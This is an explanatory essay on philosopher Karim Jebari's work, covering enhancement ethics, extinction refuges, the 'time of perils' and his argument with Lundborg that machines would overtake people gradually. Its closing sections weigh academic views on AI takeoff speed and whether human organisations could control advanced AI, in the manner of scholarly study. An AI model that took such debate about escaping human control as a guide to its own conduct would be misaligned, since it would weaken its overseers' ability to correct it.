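# Karim Jebari on unknown extinction risks and artificial general intelligence

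## Jebari's career and his philosophy of emerging technology

Karim Jebari is a philosopher at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm. He writes about emerging technology, human extinction and artificial intelligence, and his best-known paper proposes a way to prepare for extinction events that nobody has foreseen. He came to these subjects from applied ethics. His early work was about brain implants, biomedical ways of making people more moral, and re-creating extinct species, all technologies that barely existed or did not exist yet.

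Jebari trained at KTH, the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. *Dissertations*, the KTH philosophy division's list of its theses, includes two by him, one for a licentiate (a Swedish research degree that students can take on the way to a doctorate) and one for a doctorate. The licentiate thesis, *Crucial Considerations* (2012), collects three essays, on brain-machine interfaces, public deliberation and moral enhancement. The doctoral thesis, *Human Enhancement and Technological Uncertainty* (2014), includes all three and adds four more. He defended it on 12 December 2014.

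Jebari writes in *Karim Jebari*, his profile on the institute's website, that he recently led the Mimir Center, a large research project on the long-term future. Its researchers studied topics including climate change and animal suffering, and Jebari has been developing a board game there meant to bring research findings to policymakers. He is also writing a popular science book on how the climate crisis interacts with security policy. His current research project, under the political theorist Eva Erman, covers AI and the future of work, automated decisions in the public sector, and unstated assumptions in the debate about superintelligence.

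His papers range widely. PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, lists a 2024 article on whether contact with extraterrestrials would end in mutual destruction. He and his co-authors think the likely presence of many other, unseen civilisations could prevent it. In a 2022 article, also listed there, Jebari argues that environmentalists who would welcome the collapse of industrial civilisation should take a longer view and consider that the biosphere itself will eventually be destroyed.

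### Some terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of another event that permanently and drastically reduces what intelligent life from Earth can achieve. A permanent worldwide dictatorship could count, even if it killed nobody. Jebari sometimes uses the term more narrowly, for threats to humanity's survival.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual task. Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds people across many fields, though Jebari and his co-author Joakim Lundborg also apply the word to a machine that beats people at one narrow goal. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine ability caused by AI improving itself or its successors. The argument that one could happen has four steps:

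1. Designing AI systems is itself an intellectual task.
2. An AI that is better at this task than its human designers could therefore build a better AI than they could.
3. The new AI would also be better at designing AI, so it could improve on itself in turn.
4. If each round of improvement makes the next one at least as large or as fast, machine ability soon leaves human ability far behind.

Most of the disagreement is about the fourth step. If each round of self-improvement adds only half as much ability as the round before, the total gain never exceeds twice the first gain, however many rounds there are. Self-improvement therefore leads to an explosion only if the gains don't shrink too quickly from one round to the next.

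### Judging a technology before its effects are known

Decision theorists distinguish risk from uncertainty. Under risk, the decision-maker knows the possible outcomes and how probable each one is. A surgeon who has records of thousands of identical operations is in roughly this position. The standard advice is to multiply the value *v* of each outcome by its probability *p*, add up the results, and choose the option with the highest sum:

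expected value = *p*₁*v*₁ + *p*₂*v*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*v*ₙ

In some decisions under uncertainty, only the probabilities are unknown. The decision-maker can still list the possible outcomes and apply a cautious rule, such as choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Deciding is harder when the list is incomplete, because a missing outcome can't be assigned a value or a probability. Jebari holds that a decision theory built on a fixed model of possible outcomes cannot properly handle events that nobody foresaw.

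New technologies usually leave people uncertain in both ways, and this uncertainty is roughly what the seven essays of the doctorate have in common. *Human enhancement and technological uncertainty*, the Institute for Futures Studies' announcement of the thesis, describes the shared problem as one of timing, because people often learn only years later whether a technology has helped or harmed them, and anyone who wants a say in the matter has to assess it before then. Some essays fit this theme less closely than others. The one on medical priorities is mostly about what healthcare is for, and its argument doesn't depend on new technology.

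Critics of this kind of ethics are concerned that it leads readers to worry about an imagined future as though it were on its way. A writer begins with "if this technology became possible" and then describes consequences that seem to need attention now. By the end of the argument, the writer has dropped the "if". This concern applies to essays on brain implants about as much as to any others. Jebari's best answer is probably the method in his second essay, which he wrote with Sven Ove Hansson, a philosopher of risk at KTH.

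### Convergence seminars

The method rests on hypothetical retrospection. A person facing a decision imagines several futures that could follow from each option, some good and some bad. At the end of each one, she imagines looking back and asks whether she could still defend her choice, given what she knew when she made it. She looks for an option she could defend in every future she has considered.

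This differs from asking whether she would be happy with the outcome. A driver who gets home safely after drinking heavily has still made an indefensible choice, and a patient who dies in a well-judged operation may have chosen correctly. The idea also doesn't require anyone to put a probability on each future, so it suits technologies for which no probabilities exist.

Hansson also uses hypothetical retrospection as the last step of a procedure for handling what he calls mere possibility arguments, which rest on the bare possibility that an action will have some effect. For example, someone might argue that brain implants should be banned because they might let governments read minds. The first step is to look for possibility arguments that support other conclusions, such as that implants might also let paralysed people speak. Scientists then try to make the arguments more specific or to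 refute them. Two symmetry tests then check whether an equally good argument of the same type cancels the original one. Arguments that survive are weighed by how novel the feared effect is, whether it would be unlimited in space and time, and whether it would interfere with complex systems.

A convergence seminar turns this into a group discussion for members of the public. It has three phases:

- The participants split into three groups, and each group discusses a different scenario of how the technology might develop.
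- They regroup, so that each new group contains people from all three of the earlier ones. Everyone now has to deal with people who have spent the first phase in a different future.
- All the participants meet for a closing discussion.

In a 2013 paper, Jebari and Hansson reported on five European seminars of this kind about brain-machine interfaces, which use electrodes to connect the brain directly to a machine. Researchers had earlier piloted the format on nanobiotechnology in Visby, Sheffield, Lublin and Porto. Participants in the pilot wanted the technology used to address environmental and medical problems and the needs of developing countries. Many raised concerns about equality, and participants disagreed about how tightly governments should regulate companies. In a questionnaire, they said the range of scenarios and other participants' views had influenced their advice.

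That is modest evidence that the method works as its designers intended. People who have just spent hours in a discussion may well overstate how much it moved them, and advice can change without getting better. Still, the design helps with the disappearing "if", because participants who have to reconcile three incompatible futures are less likely to mistake one of them for a forecast.

The larger limitation is that the seminars can only cover scenarios the organisers think of. They therefore help when probabilities are unknown, but much less when the possible outcomes are unknown. Jebari took up that harder case in the seventh essay of the thesis, where he proposed refuges that could withstand many different catastrophes.

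### Moral enhancement

The third essay is about moral bioenhancement, the use of biomedical means such as drugs or brain stimulation to make people more moral. In *Towards a systematic evaluation of moral bioenhancement*, Kudlek (2022) traces the case for it to the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu. They argued in 2008 that scientific progress has become a danger to human survival, while human moral psychology has lagged behind. People still care far more about those close to them, and about the near future, than about distant strangers or later generations. Persson and Savulescu think that upbringing and education matter a great deal but will not be enough.

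Jebari asked what such a treatment should change and distinguished three possibilities. Behavioural enhancement changes what a person does. A device that stopped someone from hitting people would count, regardless of how the wearer felt about them. Emotional enhancement changes how a person feels about particular kinds of behaviour. Dispositional enhancement strengthens lasting tendencies such as empathy and inequity aversion, the dislike of unfair shares. According to Kudlek, these dispositions underlie a person's readiness to respond in a socially appropriate way in a given context.

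Jebari favours a combination of emotional and dispositional enhancement. A device that blocks behaviour covers only the acts its designers thought of, whereas an empathetic person can respond to a situation that nobody planned for. Changing an emotion can address a specific failing, such as a violent temper, that more empathy might not correct. In practice, however, the two kinds of enhancement can be hard to separate. Kudlek classes Persson and Savulescu's proposal as emotional enhancement, yet they want to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice, which look a lot like dispositions.

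Leaving out behavioural enhancement also makes a familiar objection easier to answer. The philosopher John Harris holds that moral enhancement would take away the "freedom to fall", or to choose wrongly. This objection seems strongest against something like the God Machine, an imaginary computer that predicts people's decisions and prevents the atrocious ones. Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, reply that even the God Machine would leave people extensive freedom, and that protecting victims justifies the restriction. They add that effective moral bioenhancement presupposes moral reasoning and does not undermine it. The objection is weaker against enhancement that changes only emotions and dispositions, since the person still makes the decision.

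A more important objection for Jebari is that stronger moral feelings may not make anyone more moral. Harris warned that altering emotions directly could lead to moral decline. In *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, Douglas (2011) replied that Harris's concerns show only that such enhancement is sometimes impermissible, but he granted that this one might become more troubling with further argument. The concern also applies to dispositions. Kudlek cites the point that a suicide bomber can be altruistic and empathetic towards the cause he dies for; giving him more empathy might just make him more devoted.

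Kudlek also reports a reply from Earp and colleagues, who distinguish capacities such as empathy from the higher-order ability to recognise when empathy is appropriate and to feel or suppress it accordingly. They say enhancement should aim at the higher-order ability. This deals with the bomber, but knowing when empathy is appropriate is a large part of moral judgement. The treatment would therefore have to improve people's judgement, which is much harder than making them feel more empathy.

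There is also some doubt about whether a treatment could target empathy at all. *Biomedical Moral Enhancement and the Problem of Core Moral Dispositions* uses empathy as its test case and concludes that such dispositions come from folk psychology, the everyday vocabulary for talking about minds, and have no well-defined counterpart in cognitive neuroscience. If that is right, it is a bigger problem for the dispositional half of Jebari's proposal than for the emotional half. Kudlek mentions work on serotonin and testosterone as a possible way to reduce undue aggression, and researchers can test for such an effect without first agreeing on what empathy is.

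In another essay, on sensory enhancement, Jebari treats the senses of other vertebrates as proof of what is biologically possible to create in humans. In an essay on medical priorities, he rejects the principle that healthcare should treat disease before any other problem, and argues that it should focus on specific problems and what medicine can do about them. In a third, on extinct species, he argues that if species have intrinsic value and humanity has a collective responsibility to protect them from extinction, then humans ought to re-create the species they wiped out.

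### AI in Amazon's warehouses

Jebari has since applied the same interest in technology and human capacities to a technology already in use. In "AI4People or People4AI?", a short paper from 2023, Engström and Jebari compare a leading framework for AI ethics, published by Luciano Floridi and colleagues in 2018, with the experience of workers in Amazon's warehouses. The first of the framework's five principles is that AI should benefit people. Floridi and colleagues describe four ways it could do so: helping people to realise themselves, giving them more power to act, increasing what they can achieve, and strengthening the ties between them.

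Engström and Jebari start by observing that robots are bad at handling objects as varied as balls, pens and sweaters, so Amazon still needs people to do it. Cameras and algorithms, however, are cheap and effective at monitoring those workers. Before the robots came in 2014, workers walked around the warehouse to find the items in an order. Afterwards they stood at one workstation while robots brought the shelves to them. Their work became more repetitive, and they talked to each other less. Software counted how many items they scanned per hour, games rewarded speed, and managers could discipline those who fell behind. One former employee recalled that the expected rate rose from 120 items to 280 in three years, while the permitted error rate fell from one in 1,000 to one in 2,200.

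In data from more than 150 Amazon warehouses, the rate of serious injuries, those that cost a worker days off or lead to restricted duties, also rose by 33% between 2016 and 2019, to 7.7 per 100 workers. The rate was higher in warehouses with robots in every one of those years. According to a coalition of four labour unions, Amazon's serious injury rate in 2020 was almost 80% higher than that of other companies' warehouses.

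This looks bad on each of the framework's four promises. The workers are monitored and hurt, they repeat a few motions until they are tired, and they have little chance to talk to anyone. Amazon has benefited from the same robots, which let it hold more stock and retrieve it faster.

The evidence is limited because it comes largely from investigative journalism and unions, and because comparing warehouses with and without robots cannot separate the effect of the robots from that of the quotas. Workers mostly blamed the quotas and the pace. Amazon points to the skilled jobs that automation has created, such as those in maintenance and robotics engineering, and to its spending on retraining. These benefit workers who move into the new jobs, but do not resolve the complaints of those still packing boxes. Kowalski (2025) finds opinion on warehouse robots still divided between those who expect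 less autonomy and more intrusive control and those who expect better jobs. The monitoring has continued. Fairwork (2024), a research project on working conditions, describes an Amazon worker who has to keep up an acceptable "rate" to avoid possible discipline and does not really know how the company calculates it.

The principle that AI should benefit people can still be sound when a company falls short of it, but Engström and Jebari dispute the optimism that tends to accompany the principle. They argue that whether machines take over the worst parts of human labour depends on how much power the various parties in the labour market have, so they regard the social effects of AI at work as primarily a political issue. They see the main conflict as one between the people who decide how to use the technology and the people who have to adapt to it.

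## Preparing for extinction risks that nobody has foreseen

Jebari's best-known paper is the thesis essay on refuges, *Existential Risks* (Jebari 2014), published online in 2014 and in print in 2015. It deals with the catastrophes that convergence seminars can't cover. Jebari calls them "black swan extinction events", meaning possible extinction events that nobody has foreseen. The term "black swan" comes from the writer Nassim Taleb, who uses it for rare, high-impact events outside normal expectations.

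The argument has five steps:

1. Lists of extinction risks are probably incomplete, so some of these risks are unknown.
2. Extinction would be so great a loss that even the unknown risks deserve attention, and possibly a lot of money.
3. Probabilistic risk analysis can't deal with them, because it starts from a list of possible outcomes.
4. Engineers also face failures they can't foresee, and they limit the damage with rules of thumb that work without knowledge of the cause.
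5. People should therefore try the same rules against extinction.

The first step is hard to dispute. Only a few scholars have compiled lists of extinction risks, and Jebari thinks it would be arrogant to assume that they have found them all. He adds that people tend to assume that the worst thing that can happen is the worst thing that already has, even though that event was itself unprecedented.

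For the second step, Jebari relies on the astronomer Carl Sagan, who saw a huge difference between a disaster that kills 99% of humanity and one that kills everybody. If humans last ten million years, which Jebari gives as roughly the average for a successful mammal species, trillions of people may still be born. Some moral theories give no weight to people who may never exist, but Jebari replies that anyone unsure which theory is right should give some weight to the theories that count them. His argument is a reason to take extinction seriously, but it doesn't help much to choose between precautions, since stakes this large could justify almost any of them.

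The fourth step compares the causes of failures in complex systems with the causes of black swan extinction events. Complex systems such as nuclear power plants usually fail because of unforeseen circumstances, gaps in theory, heavier loads than expected or human error. Any of these could also lead to a black swan extinction event. For example, an attempt to cool the planet could go disastrously wrong because scientists understand the climate poorly.

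The argument is weakest where it applies engineering rules to human extinction. Engineers trust their rules because bridges and reactors have failed many times, and investigators could see which precautions would have helped. Nobody has a record like that for human extinction. The analogy is therefore a better reason to try the rules than to expect them to work. Jebari mostly argues only for trying them, though his abstract also calls the resulting strategy effective.

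### Safety factors and safety barriers

A safety factor is the largest load that doesn't cause a given failure, divided by the load that the operators allow. In Jebari's example, calculations show that a bridge can support 100 tons. The operators could allow only 50 tons, for a safety factor of 2, or only 10 tons, for a factor of 10. They give up much of the bridge's capacity, but the bridge may then survive a flaw in the steel or a mistake in the calculations, even if nobody foresaw the specific problem.

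Jebari thinks humanity's numbers and wide distribution work in a similar way. Few plausible catastrophes would kill everyone, partly because people are so numerous and live on most of the planet's land. Population growth therefore has an advantage, though people often regard it as a problem. The comparison is loose, because nobody knows what "load" eight billion people can bear, and a larger population may help cause some of the disasters it is meant to protect against.

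Jebari makes the same case for diversity. Farmers prefer similar animals that grow fast and produce tender meat, but one unknown pathogen could then kill a large share of them. Human diversity may matter too, and he warns against increasing only the kind that helps against a familiar threat, such as variety in immune systems. Nobody knows which kind will matter, so he concludes that any kind strengthens the system, other things being equal. That seems too strong, because diversity helps when only one group needs to survive but can hurt when a single group could cause the disaster. For example, having many different biological weapons programmes does not make the world safer.

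A safety barrier is a physical or institutional obstacle meant to stop a failure, or limit its damage, even if every other barrier fails. Barriers should be independent, so that the failure of one doesn't cause the others to fail, and as diverse as possible, so that a threat that gets past one doesn't automatically get past the next. A medieval fortress had a moat, then high walls, then soldiers with boiling oil, and sometimes a secret way out for the nobility. Modern examples include lifeboats and nuclear reactors that shut down without an operator.

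Multiple barriers give much less protection if a single cause can defeat them all. Suppose three barriers each fail one time in ten. If their failures are independent, all three fail together once in 1,000 times (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If a shared cause, such as a power cut, defeats all three 5% of the time, they fail together about once in 20 times, or 50 times as often, even if each barrier still fails only one time in ten overall. A fourth barrier that needed the same power supply would hardly help.

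### A refuge for 150 people

Jebari's main example of a barrier against extinction is a refuge. This is an isolated, self-sufficient and continuously inhabited shelter, meant to preserve the species rather than to save as many lives as possible. He would put it underground, perhaps in an old mine or a disused bunker.

About 150 people would live there. This is Dunbar's number, the anthropologist Robin Dunbar's estimate of how many stable relationships one person can maintain. It is well above 80, which Jebari takes to be the smallest group from which the species could recover. Most residents would be between 18 and 40, and frozen fertilised eggs would add genetic variety. The state would draft residents at random, as American courts draft jurors, and compensate them for lost income. It would screen out people likely to react badly to confinement. Residents would change every year or so, and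 newcomers would first spend at least a few weeks in quarantine. A small crew of engineers, doctors, psychologists and horticulturalists would also live there.

The refuge has to be inhabited all the time because some diseases have a long incubation period. The economist Robin Hanson had proposed selling the right to enter a shelter, so that the price would indicate how likely people thought a catastrophe was. Jebari objects that people who entered only once they were alarmed might already be infected and bring the disease in with them.

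The refuge would hold provisions for at least a few decades and grow some of its food with hydroponics and fish tanks. Indoor farming needs a lot of electricity, so Jebari wants a small nuclear reactor and mentions a Toshiba design that can run for 30 years without refuelling. He also wants tools, manuals and solar cells for the people who come out, because earlier generations have used up the coal and oil that were easy to extract.

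His own example of a cobalt bomb, a nuclear weapon designed to spread radioactive cobalt, is hard to reconcile with these figures. He estimates that it would make an area lethal for about 60 years, twice the life of the reactor. Most of the people who eventually came out would have been born underground.

### What it would cost

Jebari compares the cost of the refuge with that of a Moon colony, which others have proposed as a way to survive a catastrophe on Earth. For the colony, he multiplies a think tank's cost estimate for a four-person base by 20. For the refuge, he starts from the cost of an Ohio-class submarine, which also has a reactor and a crew of about the right size, and allows for ten times that amount.

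| | People | Cost to build | Cost per person | Running cost per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moon base | 4 | $35 billion | $8.75 billion | $7.35 billion |
| Moon colony | 80 | $700 billion | $8.75 billion | about $150 billion |
| Ohio-class submarine | 155 | $2 billion | $13 million | no figure |
| Refuge, at ten times the submarine's cost | 150 | $20 billion | $133 million | no figure |

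On these figures, the colony costs 35 times as much as the refuge. The true ratio could be quite different, since costs probably don't rise in proportion to the number of colonists, and Jebari thinks the original estimate was optimistic. The refuge would still very likely be cheaper.

The comparison leaves out several things, including the cost of running the refuge, which would have to screen, quarantine and pay about 150 new people a year. Unlike a submarine, which returns to port for food, the refuge would have to feed its residents for decades and store what they need to restart industry. A Moon colony would also be far from whatever happened on Earth, though Jebari doubts that children could grow up healthy in such low gravity.

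The Moon is also a weak alternative to compare a refuge with. A government with $20 billion would more likely weigh a refuge against better pandemic defences, or against the food stockpiles that Jebari himself describes as relatively cheap and probably effective. A refuge that worked perfectly would save about 150 of the people now alive, so almost all of its value lies in their descendants.

### Problems with the design

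The shelter's location would be a state secret, so that desperate or infected people couldn't force their way in. But with 150 new residents a year, 3,000 people would have lived there after 20 years. Governments have struggled to keep much simpler secrets. The United States built a bunker for Congress under a resort in West Virginia, and a journalist exposed it in the early 1990s, as Beckstead recounts in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (2015). A government could perhaps bring residents in without telling them where they were, but that would make "shelter service" much less attractive.

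The site should also be far from cities, which are targets in a nuclear war and likely sources of hostile groups afterwards. But the survivors will need rich soil, surface water and a mild climate, and most places with these are already full of people. Jebari acknowledges that these requirements conflict and says planners would have to weigh them site by site.

Infections could enter a refuge when its residents are replaced. Suppose, for illustration, that a new disease spreads unnoticed for three months, that quarantine lasts one month, and that all the residents change on the same date each year. Anyone who entered quarantine in the first two of those three months could carry the disease inside before doctors knew to look for it. There is a one in six chance that the yearly changeover falls in those two months. Several refuges that changed their residents in different months would be much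 safer than one, and Jebari expects rich and middle-income countries to be able to afford at least one each.

COVID-19 provides some evidence on whether a refuge can work without a perfect seal. In *Pandemic refuges*, Baum and Adams (2023) studied the first two years of the pandemic and found that several jurisdictions had kept the spread low, including China, despite its having the world's longest land border. According to The Star's *China and Western Australia hailed as pandemic refuges despite lacking geographic advantage* (2022), they concluded that refuges should be able to suppress outbreaks as well as avoid them. A bunker would therefore need isolation rooms inside as well as quarantine at the entrance. China's success lasted about three years, until it gave up most of its restrictions at the end of 2022 and the virus spread quickly. Jebari has in mind refuges that last for decades.

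The residents might also open the doors too early, for instance to look for relatives. Jebari suggests a temporary automatic lock, which a dramatic fall in the global stock index could trigger, or a rule that a majority must agree before the doors open. Stock markets also crash when nobody is in danger, so the lock would sometimes trap people for no reason. He admits that too little is known about how people would behave, and he expects to learn from each year's residents what causes conflict and depression. Observing them would probably help with boredom and quarrels, but it would reveal less about how people cope when everyone they knew outside may be dead, because residents in a normal year know they are going home.

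### Which catastrophes a refuge could help with

A well-designed refuge could still be useless in most catastrophes. Beckstead points out that a refuge makes a difference only if a global catastrophe happens, the people inside survive it, and they can then help civilisation recover when nobody outside could. He reviews the catastrophes that other writers have proposed and finds that most fail the second or third condition. Some, such as an alien invasion or self-replicating nanomachines that consume the biosphere, would also kill the people in the refuge. Earthquakes and hurricanes would leave so many survivors that the refuge wouldn't matter. Refuges would also do little about very long-term damage to the environment.

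This leaves very few cases in which the residents might be the only survivors. The best candidates are a pandemic engineered to kill everyone and Jebari's cobalt bomb, and Beckstead doubts both. A pandemic would have to reach submarine crews and more than 100 largely uncontacted peoples. Nobody is publicly known to have built a cobalt bomb, and its radioactive material would probably not spread evenly enough to kill everyone.

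Jebari could answer that his refuge is meant for catastrophes that nobody has foreseen. Beckstead thinks this reply is unlikely to succeed. He argues that if refuges don't suit the known cases, we should assume by default that they won't suit an unknown one, and that the reasons seem to generalise. The default assumption is questionable because the known scenarios are those people found easy to imagine, and they may not be typical. His second argument is stronger because it concerns how much damage a catastrophe does, whatever the cause. The refuge would be decisive only if an unforeseen event killed everyone in submarines, private bunkers and remote forests but spared 150 people underground. That range is narrow, but no other preparation would cover the events within it. The refuge's value therefore depends on the probability of such an event, which nobody can estimate.

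Beckstead thinks refuges are more promising for food crises and social collapse. A refuge would add almost nothing to the world's stock of food or skills, but it might keep one well-organised group isolated and fully supplied in one place. Even so, he suspects that work on biosecurity, nuclear security and emergency food production would do more good.

Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015), in *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, are more favourable to refuges. Like Jebari, they want refuges to be secret, self-sufficient and always inhabited. Their ideal is "surface-independence", or complete isolation from the Earth's surface, which a refuge could achieve underground, underwater or in space. They also warn that its own heat would eventually make an underground refuge too hot, a problem to which Jebari gives little attention. Its builders would have to pipe the heat away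 or choose a site near flowing groundwater or in ice. Making food by chemical synthesis would use less energy than growing it, though the residents might not enjoy eating it.

*Islands, nuclear winter and trade disruption*, Boyd and Wilson's summary of their own research, considers whole islands as refuges from nuclear war, volcanic eruptions and asteroid impacts that block sunlight by filling the stratosphere with soot or dust. Such disasters cause the food crises in which Beckstead thought a refuge might be useful, and an inhabited island already has farms, tools and far more than 150 people. *Islands as refuges* attributes to both Jebari and Beckstead the view that most catastrophes are too small or too large for refuges to help. That is Beckstead's conclusion, whereas Jebari expected refuges to work in a wide range of scenarios. By Jebari's rule about diversity, islands and bunkers together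 should be safer than bunkers alone, because the same failure is less likely to defeat both.

Jebari's paper never mentions AI. Beckstead groups runaway AI with alien invasion because a powerful hostile force could probably find and kill any survivors easily.

### Is the danger temporary?

Jebari returned to extinction risk in 2025 with two co-written papers on whether the present is an unusually important or dangerous time. The philosopher Derek Parfit called the present "the hinge of history" and thought humanity would survive its most dangerous period if it acted wisely over the next few centuries. MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, argues that the present is not the hinge. In an earlier online essay, he had suggested that one time is more influential than another if someone who cares about the far future would rather give extra resources to a like-minded person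 living in the first time than in the second. Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replies that MacAskill's definition of an influential time leaves important ambiguities.

In *When and What Is the "Hinge of History"?*, Roussos, Adler and colleagues (2025) examine six definitions of the term from philosophers, futurists and activists and propose a new one based on decision theory. Jebari is the fifth of the six authors, so the new definition is a joint proposal. They ask whether each definition puts human agency at the centre, matters for decisions, and has implications for how people should use resources. An unstoppable asteroid, for example, would make a century decisive for humanity, but nobody's choices would make any difference. They find that no definition fully meets all three criteria. They conclude that today's risks justify strong action whether or not this is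 the most critical moment in history, and that it is more productive to focus on specific risks and decisions.

That advice doesn't fit easily with Jebari's earlier paper, in which he complained that most work on reducing risk had focused on specific risks. The two are compatible if building a refuge counts as a specific decision, but somebody who worked only on specific risks would have no reason to build one.

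The other paper, Jebari and Adler's *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* (2025), defends a related idea, the "time of perils" hypothesis. It holds that extinction risk is much higher now than it used to be, but will fall to a very low level and stay there if humanity survives the next few centuries. Jebari and Adler start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the chance of extinction or irreversible collapse this century is one in six. If the risk stays at that level, the chance of disaster within 1,000 years is 1 − (5/6)¹⁰, or 84%, and humanity can expect to last about 600 years. If the risk instead falls to one in 10,000 per century after two centuries, humanity has a 69% chance of surviving those two centuries and can then expect to last roughly a million more years. Preventing extinction now would therefore be worth far more if the danger is temporary.

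The philosopher David Thorstad has complained that hardly anyone explains why the risk should fall. Jebari and Adler answer that the world will probably develop a "world system of governance", a set of global institutions that settles disputes and helps countries to cooperate. It could be a single state or something closer to the European Union. It would reduce the risk of war between great powers, and also the rivalry that leads them to develop dangerous technology carelessly. The Soviet Union, for instance, could produce up to 90 tons of weaponised smallpox, and it accidentally released anthrax in 1979. Jebari and Adler expect AI risk to fall too, because there would be less of an arms race and countries could agree on global regulation more easily.

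They draw on three schools of international relations to argue that such a system will emerge. Some realists, who think that states mainly seek security, argue that nuclear weapons make a world without a common authority too dangerous to last. The constructivist Alexander Wendt argues that people and states want a secure right to recognition, which only a world state can enforce. He guesses that one will exist within about 200 years. Liberals expect trade, international institutions and democracy to reinforce each other until war becomes almost impossible.

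Three rival schools contain versions of this prediction, but their agreement is weaker support than it may seem, because Jebari and Adler draw mainly on the members of each school who make it. The realist John Mearsheimer thinks a world government is not feasible. He argues that states will not submit to institutions that serve powerful rivals, and that oceans prevent any one state from dominating the world. Jebari and Adler reply that drones, cyber warfare and nuclear-powered fleets have made oceans less of a barrier, but they rely on liberal theorists to answer his first argument. They cite the growth of trade from about 25% of world output in 1972 to 63% in 2022 as evidence that the system will arrive within centuries. Most of that growth came before the 2008 financial crisis, so it is risky to extrapolate. They support the claim that the system would last mainly by citing theorists who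 believe it.

Thorstad had already considered world unity and thought it would help only modestly. A world government would care about all of humanity, but the United States already cares about the 4.2% who live there, so the incentive to prevent extinction would grow only about twentyfold. Jebari and Adler make the good reply that the benefit comes from removing the rivalry between states, whatever any government cares about.

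A more serious problem comes from Jebari's own rules for safety barriers. Separate states are to some extent independent, so if one adopts a disastrous policy, the others may not. A single world state could make the same mistake everywhere at once, and if it became a dictatorship, nobody outside it could resist. Jebari and Adler restrict their argument to extinction, so a lasting dictatorship doesn't count against it, although it could still be an existential catastrophe. The version they take from the realist Daniel Deudney best avoids the problem. It would require several separate authorities to agree before anyone could use weapons of mass destruction.

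## Would machines overtake people suddenly or gradually?

Jebari and Adler expect a world system of governance to make AI safer, but it might take two centuries to arrive, and it can help only if people still have some control over AI by then. An earlier paper by Jebari and Joakim Lundborg, who then worked at Wrapp in Stockholm, gives a reason to think they might. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (published online in October 2018 and in print in March 2019) argues that machines would probably overtake people gradually, and that human organisations could control them. It responds to the case for AI risk in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014).

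### Intelligence and techne

Jebari and Lundborg distinguish intelligence, the cognitive capacity of an individual, from techne, a more general ability to solve problems with whatever is available, including technology. A woman with a computer and a good library can solve problems that would defeat her in an empty room. Her techne is greater, but she is no more intelligent. The argument has five steps:

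1. Human intelligence has not changed much over historical time, while human techne has improved considerably.
2. Techne varies more between individuals than intelligence does.
3. If machine techne were to surpass human techne, the transition would therefore probably be prolonged and not explosive.
4. Constraints of this kind imply that human organisations could control AI.
5. People should therefore work on strategies for controlling AI, and not on strategies that assume control is impossible.

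The third step is presumably based on the idea that a wide range takes longer to cross than a narrow one. A machine would overtake people with few tools and little training long before it overtook the best-equipped experts, and everyone else would have the years in between to respond.

Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky think the range of human intelligence is narrow. On a scale that also includes mice and chimpanzees, they place the dullest person and the greatest genius almost side by side. A machine that improved steadily along this scale would spend a long time below the human level and then pass everyone soon after reaching it. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) writes that Bostrom thinks superintelligence will most likely emerge either in a "fast" takeoff of minutes, hours or days, or in a "moderate" one of months or years. In one of Bostrom's models,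 the first doubling of machine intelligence takes 7.5 months. After 17.9 months machines are a thousand times as intelligent as at the start, and their intelligence approaches infinity as the time nears 18 months.

The importance of the range's width depends on how machines improve. The table illustrates this with two hypothetical cases. In one, machine ability doubles every year. In the other, the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 80% as long as the one before.

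| Gap between the weakest and strongest people | Doublings needed | Time if ability doubles every year | Time if each doubling takes 80% as long as the last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Twofold | 1 | 1 year | 1 year |
| 32-fold | 5 | 5 years | 3.4 years |
| About a thousandfold | 10 | 10 years | 4.5 years |
| About a millionfold | 20 | 20 years | 4.9 years |

Jebari and Lundborg are right that a wide range of human techne makes for a long transition if growth is a steady doubling. If growth accelerates, widening the range soon adds little time. Going from a thousandfold range to a millionfold one adds ten years with steady doubling, but less than six months with accelerating growth. The variation in human techne therefore isn't enough to show that the transition would be slow. Growth must also not accelerate too much, and people who expect an explosion disagree with Jebari and Lundborg about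 that.

### Would machines have to climb the whole range?

The claim about history is easy to accept, since the rise in IQ scores in many countries during the twentieth century was small next to the difference between a plough and a combine harvester. *When Machines Improve Machines* similarly argues that designing new machines depends on a large system of advanced tools as well as on human ingenuity. Computers already do calculations for designers that no person could do, and this has so far led to continued growth rather than an abrupt explosion. The essay borrows an example from the writer Ramez Naam, who treats the chipmaker Intel as an existing, self-improving "superintelligence".

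A machine might not have to acquire techne as slowly as people did. Each generation of people has to learn its skills again, whereas a developer can copy software in minutes. Much of the variation in people's techne also comes from what they have access to. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that researchers at the AI company OpenAI now use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents (AI systems that write and run software) in a day. Few researchers elsewhere can do that. But if a company gave a new model the same tools, data and budget as its best researchers, the model could skip much of the range of techne between everybody else and those researchers.

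Jebari and Lundborg reasonably reply that human techne rises too, because people use each new AI system as a tool. The next system then has to beat people equipped with the last one. This should delay the point at which machines overtake people, but only as long as people still add something to what the machine can do alone.

Nobody has a unit for measuring intelligence or techne, which is a problem for both sides because whether the human range is wide depends partly on the scale. Thorstad notes that the number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. By that measure, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent, which he thinks many readers will find implausible.

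Separating two meanings of "intelligence" doesn't remove the danger, either. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2021 that the standard case for existential risk from AI relies on an ambiguity in the word. Häggström (2021) replied that the case holds up under careful conceptual analysis. A machine with far more techne than any human organisation would be dangerous even if its intelligence, in Jebari and Lundborg's sense, were unremarkable.

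### Would growth accelerate?

Thorstad gives Jebari and Lundborg some of the support they need. He offers five reasons to doubt that machine intelligence will grow explosively:

- The claim is extraordinary and therefore requires very strong evidence.
- Good ideas become harder to find. For each billion dollars of research, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s.
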